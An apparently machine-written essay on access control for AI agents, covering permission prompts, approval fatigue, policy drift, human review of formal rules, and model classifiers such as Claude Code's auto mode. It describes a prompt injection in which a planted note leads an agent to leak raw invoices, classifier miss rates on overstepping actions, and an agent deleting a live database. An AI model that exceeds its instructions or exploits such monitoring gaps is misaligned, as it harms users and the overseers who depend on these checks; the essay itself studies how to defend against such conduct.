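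Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for a language interpreter, like the one above. If all three figures are shares of active users, as seems likely, about 97% of those who had written a rule had one that was close to unlimited. If the two smaller figures are shares of those who had written a rule, just under half did.

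The share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, every user would have one within about a year, so the growth can't continue for long. Users also have other ways around the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, called auto mode, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly the prompts worked. The counts come from settings files and are more reliable than a survey. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow-rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, but the rule applies again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who wrote `Bash(python:*)` for one afternoon's work in June could reactivate it months later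 without remembering that it exists.

### Changes that nobody reports

In an organization, the person who knows that a rule is out of date often cannot change it. Bauer and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access at two universities and three nonprofit organizations. Most managed doors and keys rather than files, but all of them used a computerized system. The study separates *policy makers*, who decide who should have access, from *policy implementers*, who enter those decisions into the system. Policy makers usually could not see what the system enforced, and the implementers who could see it often did not know what it should enforce.

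Six implementers said nobody had told them about staff changes that should have altered someone's access. Their records also went out of date. One implementer looked up a folder's owner to see who could approve a request and found that the owner had left the university. Another kept an index card for each person with a key, but the cards weren't updated when a lock was changed.

Exceptions caused particular trouble because people forgot about them. Four implementers tried to ban exceptions. One of them kept the system's rules uniform by having the security guards maintain a separate list of people they could let into certain rooms.

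The obvious remedy is to review access regularly. One implementer sent policy makers a monthly list of who could open which doors. Two people who received such lists checked them only once or twice a year, though they wanted to check more often, and they occasionally found someone who should not have been on the list. If a reviewer checks every six months and errors arise at a steady rate, a wrong permit lasts three months on average before anyone looks at it, and longer if the reviewer misses it.

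Linking access to another department's records worked better. At one university, the card system took its list of staff and students from the registrar, so people who left lost their access automatically. This removes a delay, but a mistake in the registrar's database also changes who can open a door, even if no one has edited an access rule.

Interviews with 13 people, none of whom worked at a commercial company, cannot establish how common these problems are. Two surveys from 2026 suggest that they are widespread, though both rely on what managers said about their own organizations. In one, Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 managers responsible for Microsoft 365 at US and UK organizations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only 43% of organizations with AI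 agents in Microsoft 365 had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying them. 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access, and 9% let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it.

Old permissions matter more once an agent can use them, because an agent that searches everything it can reach may find in seconds a file that an employee might never come across. In the same survey, 35% of respondents said that former employees' files were still available to current users, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone".

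Syskit benefits from alarming results, so comparing its respondents' answers to different questions is more informative than the totals. 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could produce a complete report for an outside auditor within an hour. An hour is a strict limit, but 55% would have needed a day or more.

A review before deployment also covers only the job the agent had at the time. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security managers in which 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. An explicit definition of what an agent may do was the control respondents named least often when asked for their main two. Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that organizations put off restricting an agent until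 they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

### Tools that change under a policy

An agent's tools often come from outside developers, who may release a new version every few days. Software developers call an update *backward compatible* if every call that worked before still works. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a compatible update can still give an agent more power.

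One example is Desktop Commander, a tool server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument, "shell", that sets which program interprets the command. Suppose a company's policy blocks commands that begin with "rm", which deletes files on Linux and Mac computers. After the update, the agent could choose PowerShell as the interpreter and delete the same files with "Remove-Item". The old rule would still pass validation because every name in it still exists.

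Ameur and colleagues propose that an approval should survive an update only if no important argument can take a new value. For an argument a, let V(a) be the values that the old version accepts and V′(a) the values that the new version accepts, and count "left out" as a value. The condition is

V′(a) ⊆ V(a)

Before the update, "shell" could only be left out, so V contained one value. After the update, "shell" could also be set to any string. V′ therefore contained values that V did not, so the user should have to approve the tool again.

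The researchers examined 604 releases of 39 tool servers. They found 580 compatible changes to a tool's inputs, of which 412 (71%) allowed something new. Many of these were harmless, such as an option to limit the number of results. But the researchers judged that at least 76 of the 580 changes (13%) affected something important, such as where data goes or which project the tool acts on. The problem is unevenly spread. Most of the changes flagged by an automatic search for suspicious argument names came from two packages, and none came from the official reference servers.

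Six of the eight clients and security scanners in the study did not ask for approval again when a tool's inputs widened, and the researchers could not determine what the other two did. In this sample, asking after every input change would have produced 1,197 approval requests, and the proposed rule would have produced 645. That is still a lot of prompts, and the Claude Code figures show how users respond to them.

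A tool can also change what an unchanged call means. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested two versions of GitHub's tool server. Both accept a request to create a repository, a store for code, that contains only a name. Version 1.4 then creates a private repository, and version 1.3 creates a public one. A company that uses version 1.4 and wants no public repositories might write:

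```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"create_repository",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input has private &&
  context.input.private == false
};
```

The rule is correct for version 1.4. If an engineer goes back to version 1.3 because of a bug, or one of several servers still runs it, the agent's usual call creates a public repository and the rule does not match it. A more reliable rule would refuse the call unless "private" is present and true. Kim and Kang confirmed that an explicit value keeps the repository private in both versions.

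Sometimes a tool's behavior changes even though its description stays the same. DBHub, a database tool, has a read-only mode, but in version 0.22.2 a certain call changed the database even in that mode. Version 0.22.6 refuses the call. In both this case and the GitHub one, the newer release was safer, so the risk came from returning to an older version. Kim and Kang's solution ties each call to the tool version the agent wrote it for, and lets another version handle the call only if an earlier check found that the call's effects would be acceptable.

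### Comparing the old policy with the new one

Software can help most with drift that comes from editing. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a tool that compares an old and a new version of a policy, as Cedar's tools do. This comparison, called *change-impact analysis*, lists the requests that are newly allowed (P_new \ P_old) or newly refused (P_old \ P_new). The user decides whether the differences were intended, so nobody has to write down beforehand what the policy should achieve.

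In the paper's example, a university lets professors view and assign both internal and external grades. Students can only receive external grades. The university then adds teaching assistants, and a careless policy author gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave lists eight newly allowed requests, which are the four below, each counted once for assistants who are also students and once for assistants who aren't.

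| Newly allowed for a teaching assistant | Intended? |
|---|---|
| View internal grades | Yes |
| Assign internal grades | Yes |
| View external grades | No |
| Assign external grades | No |

The change was not supposed to affect external grades, so a careful reader will see that something is wrong. After the author corrects the rule, only the first two rows remain. The method would also have helped the shop's administrator, because comparing the refund limits of 5000 and 30,000 would have produced a request for a $300 refund from an employee in the United States.

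Now suppose that the university has installed the corrected policy, and a clerk accidentally marks all 300 students in a course as teaching assistants. Every one of them can now assign internal grades. Write P(T, D) for the requests by real people that a policy with text T allows when the university's records are D. The drift is

P(T, D₂) \ P(T, D₁)

where D₁ and D₂ are the records before and after the mistake. Margrave compares texts, and the text has not changed, so it finds no difference. The rule still allows "a teaching assistant" to assign internal grades, and Margrave has no list of who the assistants are.

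Assumptions about people can go out of date in the same way. To avoid false alarms, Fisler and colleagues added a constraint to Margrave that nobody is both a professor and a student, so the tool ignores requests from anyone who is both. If a professor later enrolls in a course, the analysis will have skipped requests that are now possible. A later presentation of the tool, *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, includes the principle that people should not analyze policies in isolation from the systems they belong to.

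*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a change by running the real program, with its real settings and data, before and after the change. In one case, an administrator had installed a wiki extension without changing any access rules. The extension came with test files that let anyone on the internet run code on the server. Comparing the access rules would have shown no difference, but the test showed that an anonymous visitor could now open those files. Testing 193 publicly available configurations revealed 168 new vulnerabilities, 54 of which the maintainers had confirmed.

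Replaying requests from old logs can miss some effects of a change. The logs contain only what people have already tried, so they are a poor guide to what the change newly makes possible. Xiang and colleagues detected at most 80% of the effects of changes they had planted when they replayed logged requests, and all of them when they generated every combination of user, file and action.

Even a test with current data can miss a change in a tool if it checks only the policy engine's decisions. The engine allows the request to create a repository under both versions of GitHub's server, so only the result differs. Someone has to call the tool and check what it does to notice the change. *ProbeID* (2026) did this by sending the same test calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools returned different results from 22 days onward, although every server still reported its original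 version number. At least one of the seven reports current conditions, so its results should change, and a useful test has to separate such expected changes from the ones that matter.

That separation is difficult. In the same experiment, a file tool began returning a different list of the folders it was allowed to access. *ProbeID* leaves this tool out of its count because the cause was a change on the researchers' computer, not in the tool. Such a change would matter to a company whose policy allows the agent to use that tool, whatever the cause.

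## Whether reviewers catch wrong rules and dangerous commands

Most safeguards against wrong rules ultimately depend on a person's judgment. Amazon's translator and Margrave, for example, both leave a person to decide whether the result is what the organization wanted. Many agents also ask a person to approve a command before they run it. Researchers have tested how well people do both kinds of review, and the results depended heavily on what the reviewers were shown.

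### Judging what a rule allows

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for simulated robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each rule was in signal temporal logic, a formal language for constraints over time, and limited where the blue robots could go and when. Participants saw 30 pairs of a map and a rule, and chose one of three answers for each:

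- Valid: every route that satisfies the rule wins.
- Invalid: no route can satisfy the rule.
- Invalid: some route satisfies the rule and loses.

A company has to ask much the same question about an agent's policy. A rule is valid if it allows at least one route and every route it allows is a winning one. A losing route that the rule allows is a wrong permit.

On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%, but because half of the rules were valid, answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

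Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid rules and for rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they found one winning route. Suppose a rule requires the blue robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and does not mention the red player standing next to it. A reviewer finds a winning path around the red player and answers "valid", although the rule also allows a path straight into the red player. Someone who tests the shop's refund policy with only a $45 refund on a T-shirt makes the same mistake. The test shows that the policy allows one good request, but it doesn't check how the policy handles the $900 laptop.

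Participants who knew more about formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such rules, scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Presenting the rule in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English.

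The task was new to all participants, and they had no software to help them. Real reviewers know their own systems better but often face longer rules. Siu and colleagues do not apply the 45% to real robots. They also examined 25 papers that described formal rules of this kind as understandable to people. None included a test of that claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to make reviewers think harder. They gave 55 people a similar game with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Two groups had to draw example routes before answering, either three winning routes to support "valid" or one losing route to support "invalid". These groups took about twice as long as a group that drew nothing. They scored 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for the group that drew nothing, but the difference could be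 due to chance.

The exercise was flawed because three winning routes don't show that every other route wins, while a single losing route is enough to prove a rule invalid. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who answered correctly. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A solver automates this kind of search when it looks for a request that breaks a requirement.

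### Misreading "eventually"

A reviewer can also misunderstand the formula itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied this in linear temporal logic, which describes a sequence of moments with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The project began when two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the roboticist nor the audience noticed. They tested students from three years of a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before.

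One question asked for a formula saying that a red light is on at exactly one moment. If a refund takes the place of the light, the rule is that the agent issues exactly one refund. A typical wrong answer was:

```
eventually (refund and after (always (not refund)))
```

Here "after" refers to the next moment. The formula seems to say that a refund happens and no other follows. Now suppose the agent issues two:

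| Moment | Event | Is there a refund now and none later? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund | No, another follows |
| 2 | Nothing | No |
| 3 | Refund | Yes |
| 4 onward | Nothing | No |

"Eventually" needs only one "yes", and moment 3 provides it, so the formula accepts both refunds. It would also accept fifty, because no refund follows the last one. People who make this mistake read "eventually" as "the first time this happens". A correct version rules out earlier refunds:

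```
(not refund) until (refund and after (always (not refund)))
```

Twelve students in one round, three in another and two of the formal-methods researchers made this error. Three other misconceptions were common:

- **A missing "always".** "Whenever the agent makes a transfer, a log entry follows" needs "always" at the front. Without it, the formula checks only the first moment. This was the most frequent error when people wrote formulas.
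- **A weak "until".** In this logic, "x until y" requires y to happen at some point. Many participants thought that x could simply continue forever.
- **The wrong moment.** People applied a condition to the current moment when it belonged to the next one, or the reverse.

Reading formulas was easier than writing them:

| Share of wrong answers | Students, 2021 | Students, 2022 | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
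| Formula into English | 23% | 24% | 15% |
| English into formula | 47% | 47% | 28% |

These results support having software write the formula and a person read it. But a 15% error rate is high when a policy has several rules. If a reviewer has a 15% chance of misreading each formula, the chance of misreading at least one of six, the number Amazon published for its invented bank, is 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. The real figure may be lower, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that people had already gotten wrong. Error rates may also differ because rules in Amazon's Dogwood describe past events, whereas formulas in this logic describe future ones. The participants had no tool for testing a formula's meaning, and the researchers answered only two or three questions of each translation type.

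Experienced people read about 85% of formulas correctly, while Siu's participants judged only 45% of rules correctly. The studies used different people and different logics, but the gap makes sense because a reader can understand every word of a rule and still fail to work out everything it allows. That would also explain why translating the symbols into English did not help Siu's participants.

### A checked summary

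Software can work this out for the reviewer. Models describe policies fluently but imprecisely, so the PolicySummarizer tool from Vatsa and colleagues uses a model only to shorten a description that other software has derived from the policy.

In their example, a musician wants the public to download certain songs and lyrics. The policy's first statement lets everyone read every file. The second denies access to everything *except* the mp3 files in one folder and the text files in another. To find out what the public can read, a person has to combine a permission for everything with a ban that has exceptions. PolicySummarizer does it in five steps:

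1. It translates the policy into a logical formula.
2. It turns the formula into a finite-state automaton, which works like a flowchart. The automaton reads a file's address one character at a time and ends at "accept" only if the policy allows access to that file.
3. It converts the automaton into a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of texts. In the musician's case this pattern is exact but more than 4,000 characters long.
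4. A language model shortens the pattern to `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, where `.*` stands for any text and the vertical bar means "or".
5. The software counts how many addresses the two patterns have in common. If the short pattern isn't close enough to the exact one, the user sees the exact one.

With E for the addresses that the exact pattern matches and S for those that the short pattern matches, the score is

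J = |E ∩ S| / |E ∪ S|

where ∩ means the addresses in both sets and the vertical bars count them. If E has 100 addresses and S has the same 100 plus 25 more, J is 100/125, or 0.8. The musician's summary scores 1.

The user chooses the minimum score, and a minimum below 1 is risky. A pattern containing "any text" matches so many addresses that a summary could omit one exposed payroll file and still score almost exactly 1. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a score of 1 for important reviews. Even then, the count for AWS policies covers only addresses of up to 100 characters. The check is necessary because the model's pattern matched the correct one exactly for 497 of 546 AWS policies but barely overlapped with it for 27.

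Forty-one graduate students and current or former software engineers tried the tool in two tasks. In one, they had to say what a policy allowed when several narrow statements hid a broad one that opened every storage bucket. In the other, they compared two versions of a policy and listed what had changed. Everyone did each task first from the policy text and then again with the summary.

| Question | Correct from the text | Correct with the summary |
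|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 61% | 100% |
| Name an exposed file outside the reports bucket | 71% | 85% |
| What access did the change add? | 44% | 95% |
| What access did the change remove? | 39% | 93% |

The second task's two versions allowed the same requests in different words, so the correct answer to both questions was "nothing". The rise from 39% to 93% therefore shows that the summary prevented false alarms. The first row is better evidence about wrong permits. Sixteen of the 41 people failed to describe the full access that the broad statement gave when they worked from the policy text, and nobody failed with the summary.

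Some of the improvement could come from seeing each task twice. Vatsa and colleagues estimated that a second look alone might have raised the 39% to about 70%, still well below 93%. The study had only two scenarios. The summary lists only which files people can reach, so it would look the same whether a policy let them read the files or delete them.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

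Approving an agent's commands differs from reviewing its policy because the requests arrive one at a time while the person is trying to do something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, a language model that decides whether to block each one.

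| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier blocked by itself. The testers caught just 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, perhaps because those commands looked less alarming to people too.

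Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, since five out of six testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of fatigue, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

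The 13.6% is probably too low for developers working on their own projects. The testers had no database of their own at risk. A developer who did would presumably check more carefully, but the experiment cannot show how much more.

It also tested only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

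Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making auto mode the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that constant prompts do not make people safe. He also pointed out that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asked for more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use, where users, unlike testers, have something at stake. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

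Despite these results, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The earlier post says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The results and the advice are consistent if carefully reviewing a few important changes is very different from clicking through prompts all day.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

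Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in its earlier post, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone cannot prove it, because careful and careless reviewers have similar approval rates when few prompts are dangerous. If 5 out of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only those 5 approves 99.5%, and one who approves everything without reading approves 100%.

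If dangerous commands are that rare, a user who refuses 30 prompts in 1,000 must be refusing at least 25 harmless ones, perhaps because the user dislikes the agent's approach. Measuring carelessness requires commands known to be dangerous, which the experiment with the paid testers had.

When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. The plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and the user knows what the result should be. Users also see the plan before work starts, when it is easy to change. The high rejection rate suggests that people read plans and compare them with what they want.

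Users' rejections of plans don't show that they would catch a dangerous step in one. Many rejections may only mean that the user prefers a different design, and plans may need correction more often than single commands do. An approved plan also doesn't cover what the agent decides to do later. The PocketOS agent had a routine task in a test environment, and a plan for it would presumably not have mentioned deleting the live database.

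### Commands and their consequences

A command can be hard to judge even for someone who reads it carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the permission prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking permission, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

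In other cases, the danger comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer whose prompt shows only this step has no reason to refuse.

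One study tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
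| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, reviewers read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. They had to decide for themselves whether that broke the instructions. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

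Even with the plainest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them cause to be suspicious. Unsafe requests are rarer in real use, so refusals of harmless requests matter more. If the rates in the last row held for 1,000 requests of which 5 were unsafe, the reviewer would refuse about 4 unsafe requests and 141 harmless ones.

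People also differ in what they mind. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked about 60% of these seven. Of these participants, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was traveling. Yan counts both as overreach, but some participants may have been glad of the call, in which case approving it was not a mistake.

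Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. The "ask" rules gave little protection because people usually approved the action when prompted. People had approved by hand 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

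### What to put in front of a reviewer

People did worst when they had to work out for themselves the consequences of a formula, several overlapping statements or an unfamiliar command. They did better when software worked out the consequences and they only had to compare the results with what they wanted. Software cannot make that comparison for them, because it has no record of the cases that nobody wrote down.

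When the online shop raised its refund limit to help the Swedish team, a comparison of the old and new policies could have shown the head of support what the change allowed. The head of support could have approved a 300-kronor refund and objected to a $300 one in a few seconds, without knowing any Cedar. A solver that searches for any difference might return a refund of $50.01, which looks harmless, so it should also look for the largest refund the new policy allows in each currency. Hurley and colleagues similarly suggest that software could find extreme cases and show them to the reviewer.

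Approval prompts should be rare enough for people to read them. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours, and ten less than six minutes. A fixed rule can handle actions that nobody should approve in a hurry, such as deleting a live database, and harmless actions can go ahead without a prompt. People then have to judge only the few actions that depend on what they want.

With this approach, the reviewer depends on the summary. PolicySummarizer checks its short pattern against an exact one, but there is no exact version to check a summary of an agent's actions against. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the software that tracks those actions missed 13 of 120 violations. A reviewer who sees a reassuring but incomplete summary may be more willing to approve a command than one who sees only the command. Neither study tested whether people would notice a wrong summary, and Hossain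 and colleagues say that experiment is a necessary next step.

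## Should models write the rules that bind them?

Models make errors when they write access rules, and the people who review those rules miss many of them. AI agents add a complication, because the author of a policy may be the same model that has to obey it. Developers currently use models in three ways:

| Arrangement | What the model produces | What decides each tool call |
|---|---|---|
| A model drafts and a person approves | A lasting formal policy | The policy engine |
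| A model writes a policy for each task | A formal policy for that task only | The policy engine |
| A model interprets rules in ordinary language | A verdict on each call | The model |

Amazon's translator and AutoCedar both produce drafts for a person to approve. The other two arrangements leave people much less to check.

### A separate policy for each task

An email assistant may need to delete messages when its user wants to clear out spam, but not when the user wants a summary. A fixed policy has to allow deletion in both cases or in neither. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, proposed that a model write a new policy for every request. Their system, Conseca, works as follows:

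1. The user gives the agent a task. Conseca sends the request to a policy-writing model, with the tools' documentation and some information that the developer has marked as trusted.
2. For each operation, the model states whether the agent may use it, with what arguments, and why. Conseca denies everything else.
3. The agent proposes an action, and ordinary program code checks it against the policy.
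4. If the policy allows the action, it goes ahead. If not, the agent receives the stated reason and can try something else.

In the prototype, the trusted information included email addresses, file and folder names, and the date, but not the text of emails. Anyone can send an email, so if the policy writer read emails, a stranger's text could lead it to grant a permission. The agent still reads the emails but cannot change the policy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) states the more general principle that information can inform a decision without having the authority to grant permission. For example, finding a colleague's address in the company directory does not authorize an agent to send that colleague a confidential file.

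Because of this protection, the policy writer can't see the tasks in a manager's email. If the user asks the agent to carry them out, the policy writer has to guess which actions to allow.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 office tasks, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and averaged the results over five runs:

| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 |
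| Fixed, allowing no changes | 0 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |

The zero means little, because every task required a change. With Conseca, the agent completed two fewer tasks on average, partly because Conseca refused steps that were convenient but not strictly necessary. The evidence on safety is thinner, because the researchers tested only one kind of unwanted action, which is too little to estimate an error rate. They placed a message in the mailbox that asked for certain emails to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. As intended, Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

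The sample policy in the paper has several faults. The task is to answer urgent work emails, and the policy lets the agent send a message only if the subject line contains "urgent". The pattern is case-sensitive, so the engine would refuse a reply titled "Re: URGENT: server down". The agent also writes the subject line itself, so it could add the word to any message. According to the stated reason, the recipient must be on the list of work users, but the pattern appears to accept any address at the company. Someone who approved the policy after reading only the reasons would think the rule was narrower than it is. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the reasons and the rules match.

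Policies for single tasks can also leave out permissions the agent needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), Claude Haiku selected permissions for each task and left out at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks. A smaller model, RoBERTa-large, did so in 21%.

### Rules learned from past behavior

Rules can also come from logs. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Ben-Gurion University that records an agent during a trial period and turns what it did into a policy. The system groups similar tool calls, notes the order in which the agent used its tools, and takes limits such as the permitted hours from the observed values. A model condenses the file names into patterns. After the trial period, the system flags or stops anything outside the policy.

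The method assumes that the agent did nothing wrong during the trial. If it opened a personnel folder every morning because the folder seemed useful, the policy would allow it to continue. Administrators can exclude rare actions, but this is more likely to remove a legitimate yearly task than a daily bad habit. The method can also forbid actions merely because the agent didn't take them during the trial. In the paper's example, a research agent may read files only between 07:33:09 and 20:25:33, apparently the earliest and latest times in its logs. The paper calls these normal working hours, but nobody chose them, and a request to read a file at 20:30 would fail.

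The example's file pattern has a more serious problem:

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

The part in parentheses has three alternatives, and `[^\s]*` matches any text without spaces. As printed, the third alternative accepts any text file whose path has no spaces, including `./AI/budget.txt` and `./Payroll/salaries.txt`. The paper's description does not mention this. According to the caption, the pattern limits the agent to text files in the Cars and AI folders, and within AI to names that start with "ai" and end with "-2025".

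Abaev and colleagues built policies for two applications, using 60 sample runs for each. The policies caught 18 of 20 deliberate violations and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 legitimate runs. With only 20 violations, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. They also generated the legitimate test runs the same way as the sample runs, whereas a real agent's work changes over the year. When they used only 10 sample runs, the policies' patterns accepted almost any text.

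### Auto mode and rules in ordinary language

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode follows rules written in prose. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic described the design in March 2026. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project need no check by the classifier. Most other actions go to the classifier, which at that time ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its instructions are mostly fixed, but an organization can fill in three slots:

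- The *environment* lists the code repositories, storage and services that the organization trusts. By default, this is only the repository the agent is working in.
- The *block rules* describe what the agent may not do. The defaults number more than twenty and cover mass deletion, disabling logs and changing the agent's own permission settings.
- The *exceptions* allow harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise cover, such as installing software that the project already lists.

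The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing.

| | Ordinary calls blocked, out of 10,000 | Overstepping actions missed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also reverses some correct decisions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not asked it to overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier's instructions already ruled out treating a vague request as permission for a destructive action. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found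 no change that did more good than harm.

Vagueness matters even more in an independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests that had a clear goal but left the scope or risk of the action open. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all changes were file edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so these are not rates for ordinary use, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The classifier did far better on the unmistakably dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of paid testers.

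Google sells a similar service, in which a model applies a rule to each tool call without translating it into a policy language. Google Cloud gives the example of a rule against automated refunds above $75. According to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, the service uses the design behind Conseca. Like Conseca, it checks actions against the user's purpose, but a model makes the final decision instead of a program. For a dollar limit, using a model gives up the certainty of a formal rule for little benefit.

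### Claude drafts rules for its own checker

The Claude Code command `/auto-mode-setup` combines drafting, learning from past behavior and interpretation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code drafts entries for the classifier's environment, and sometimes block rules or exceptions. It uses the project's files and settings, and the hosts, storage buckets and command names in commands Claude recently ran, but it doesn't read the user's messages. The user then accepts or discards the whole draft, and can edit individual entries afterwards.

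Having Claude draft the rules saves work, and the draft may describe a company's systems better than a busy developer would. After saving the draft, Claude Code also offers to delete some overly broad allow-rules. But the draft could include a storage bucket because Claude once used it, even if Claude shouldn't have. A user who recognizes nine of ten entries may accept the tenth too, and the classifier will then treat that destination as trusted.

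### The case for model authorship

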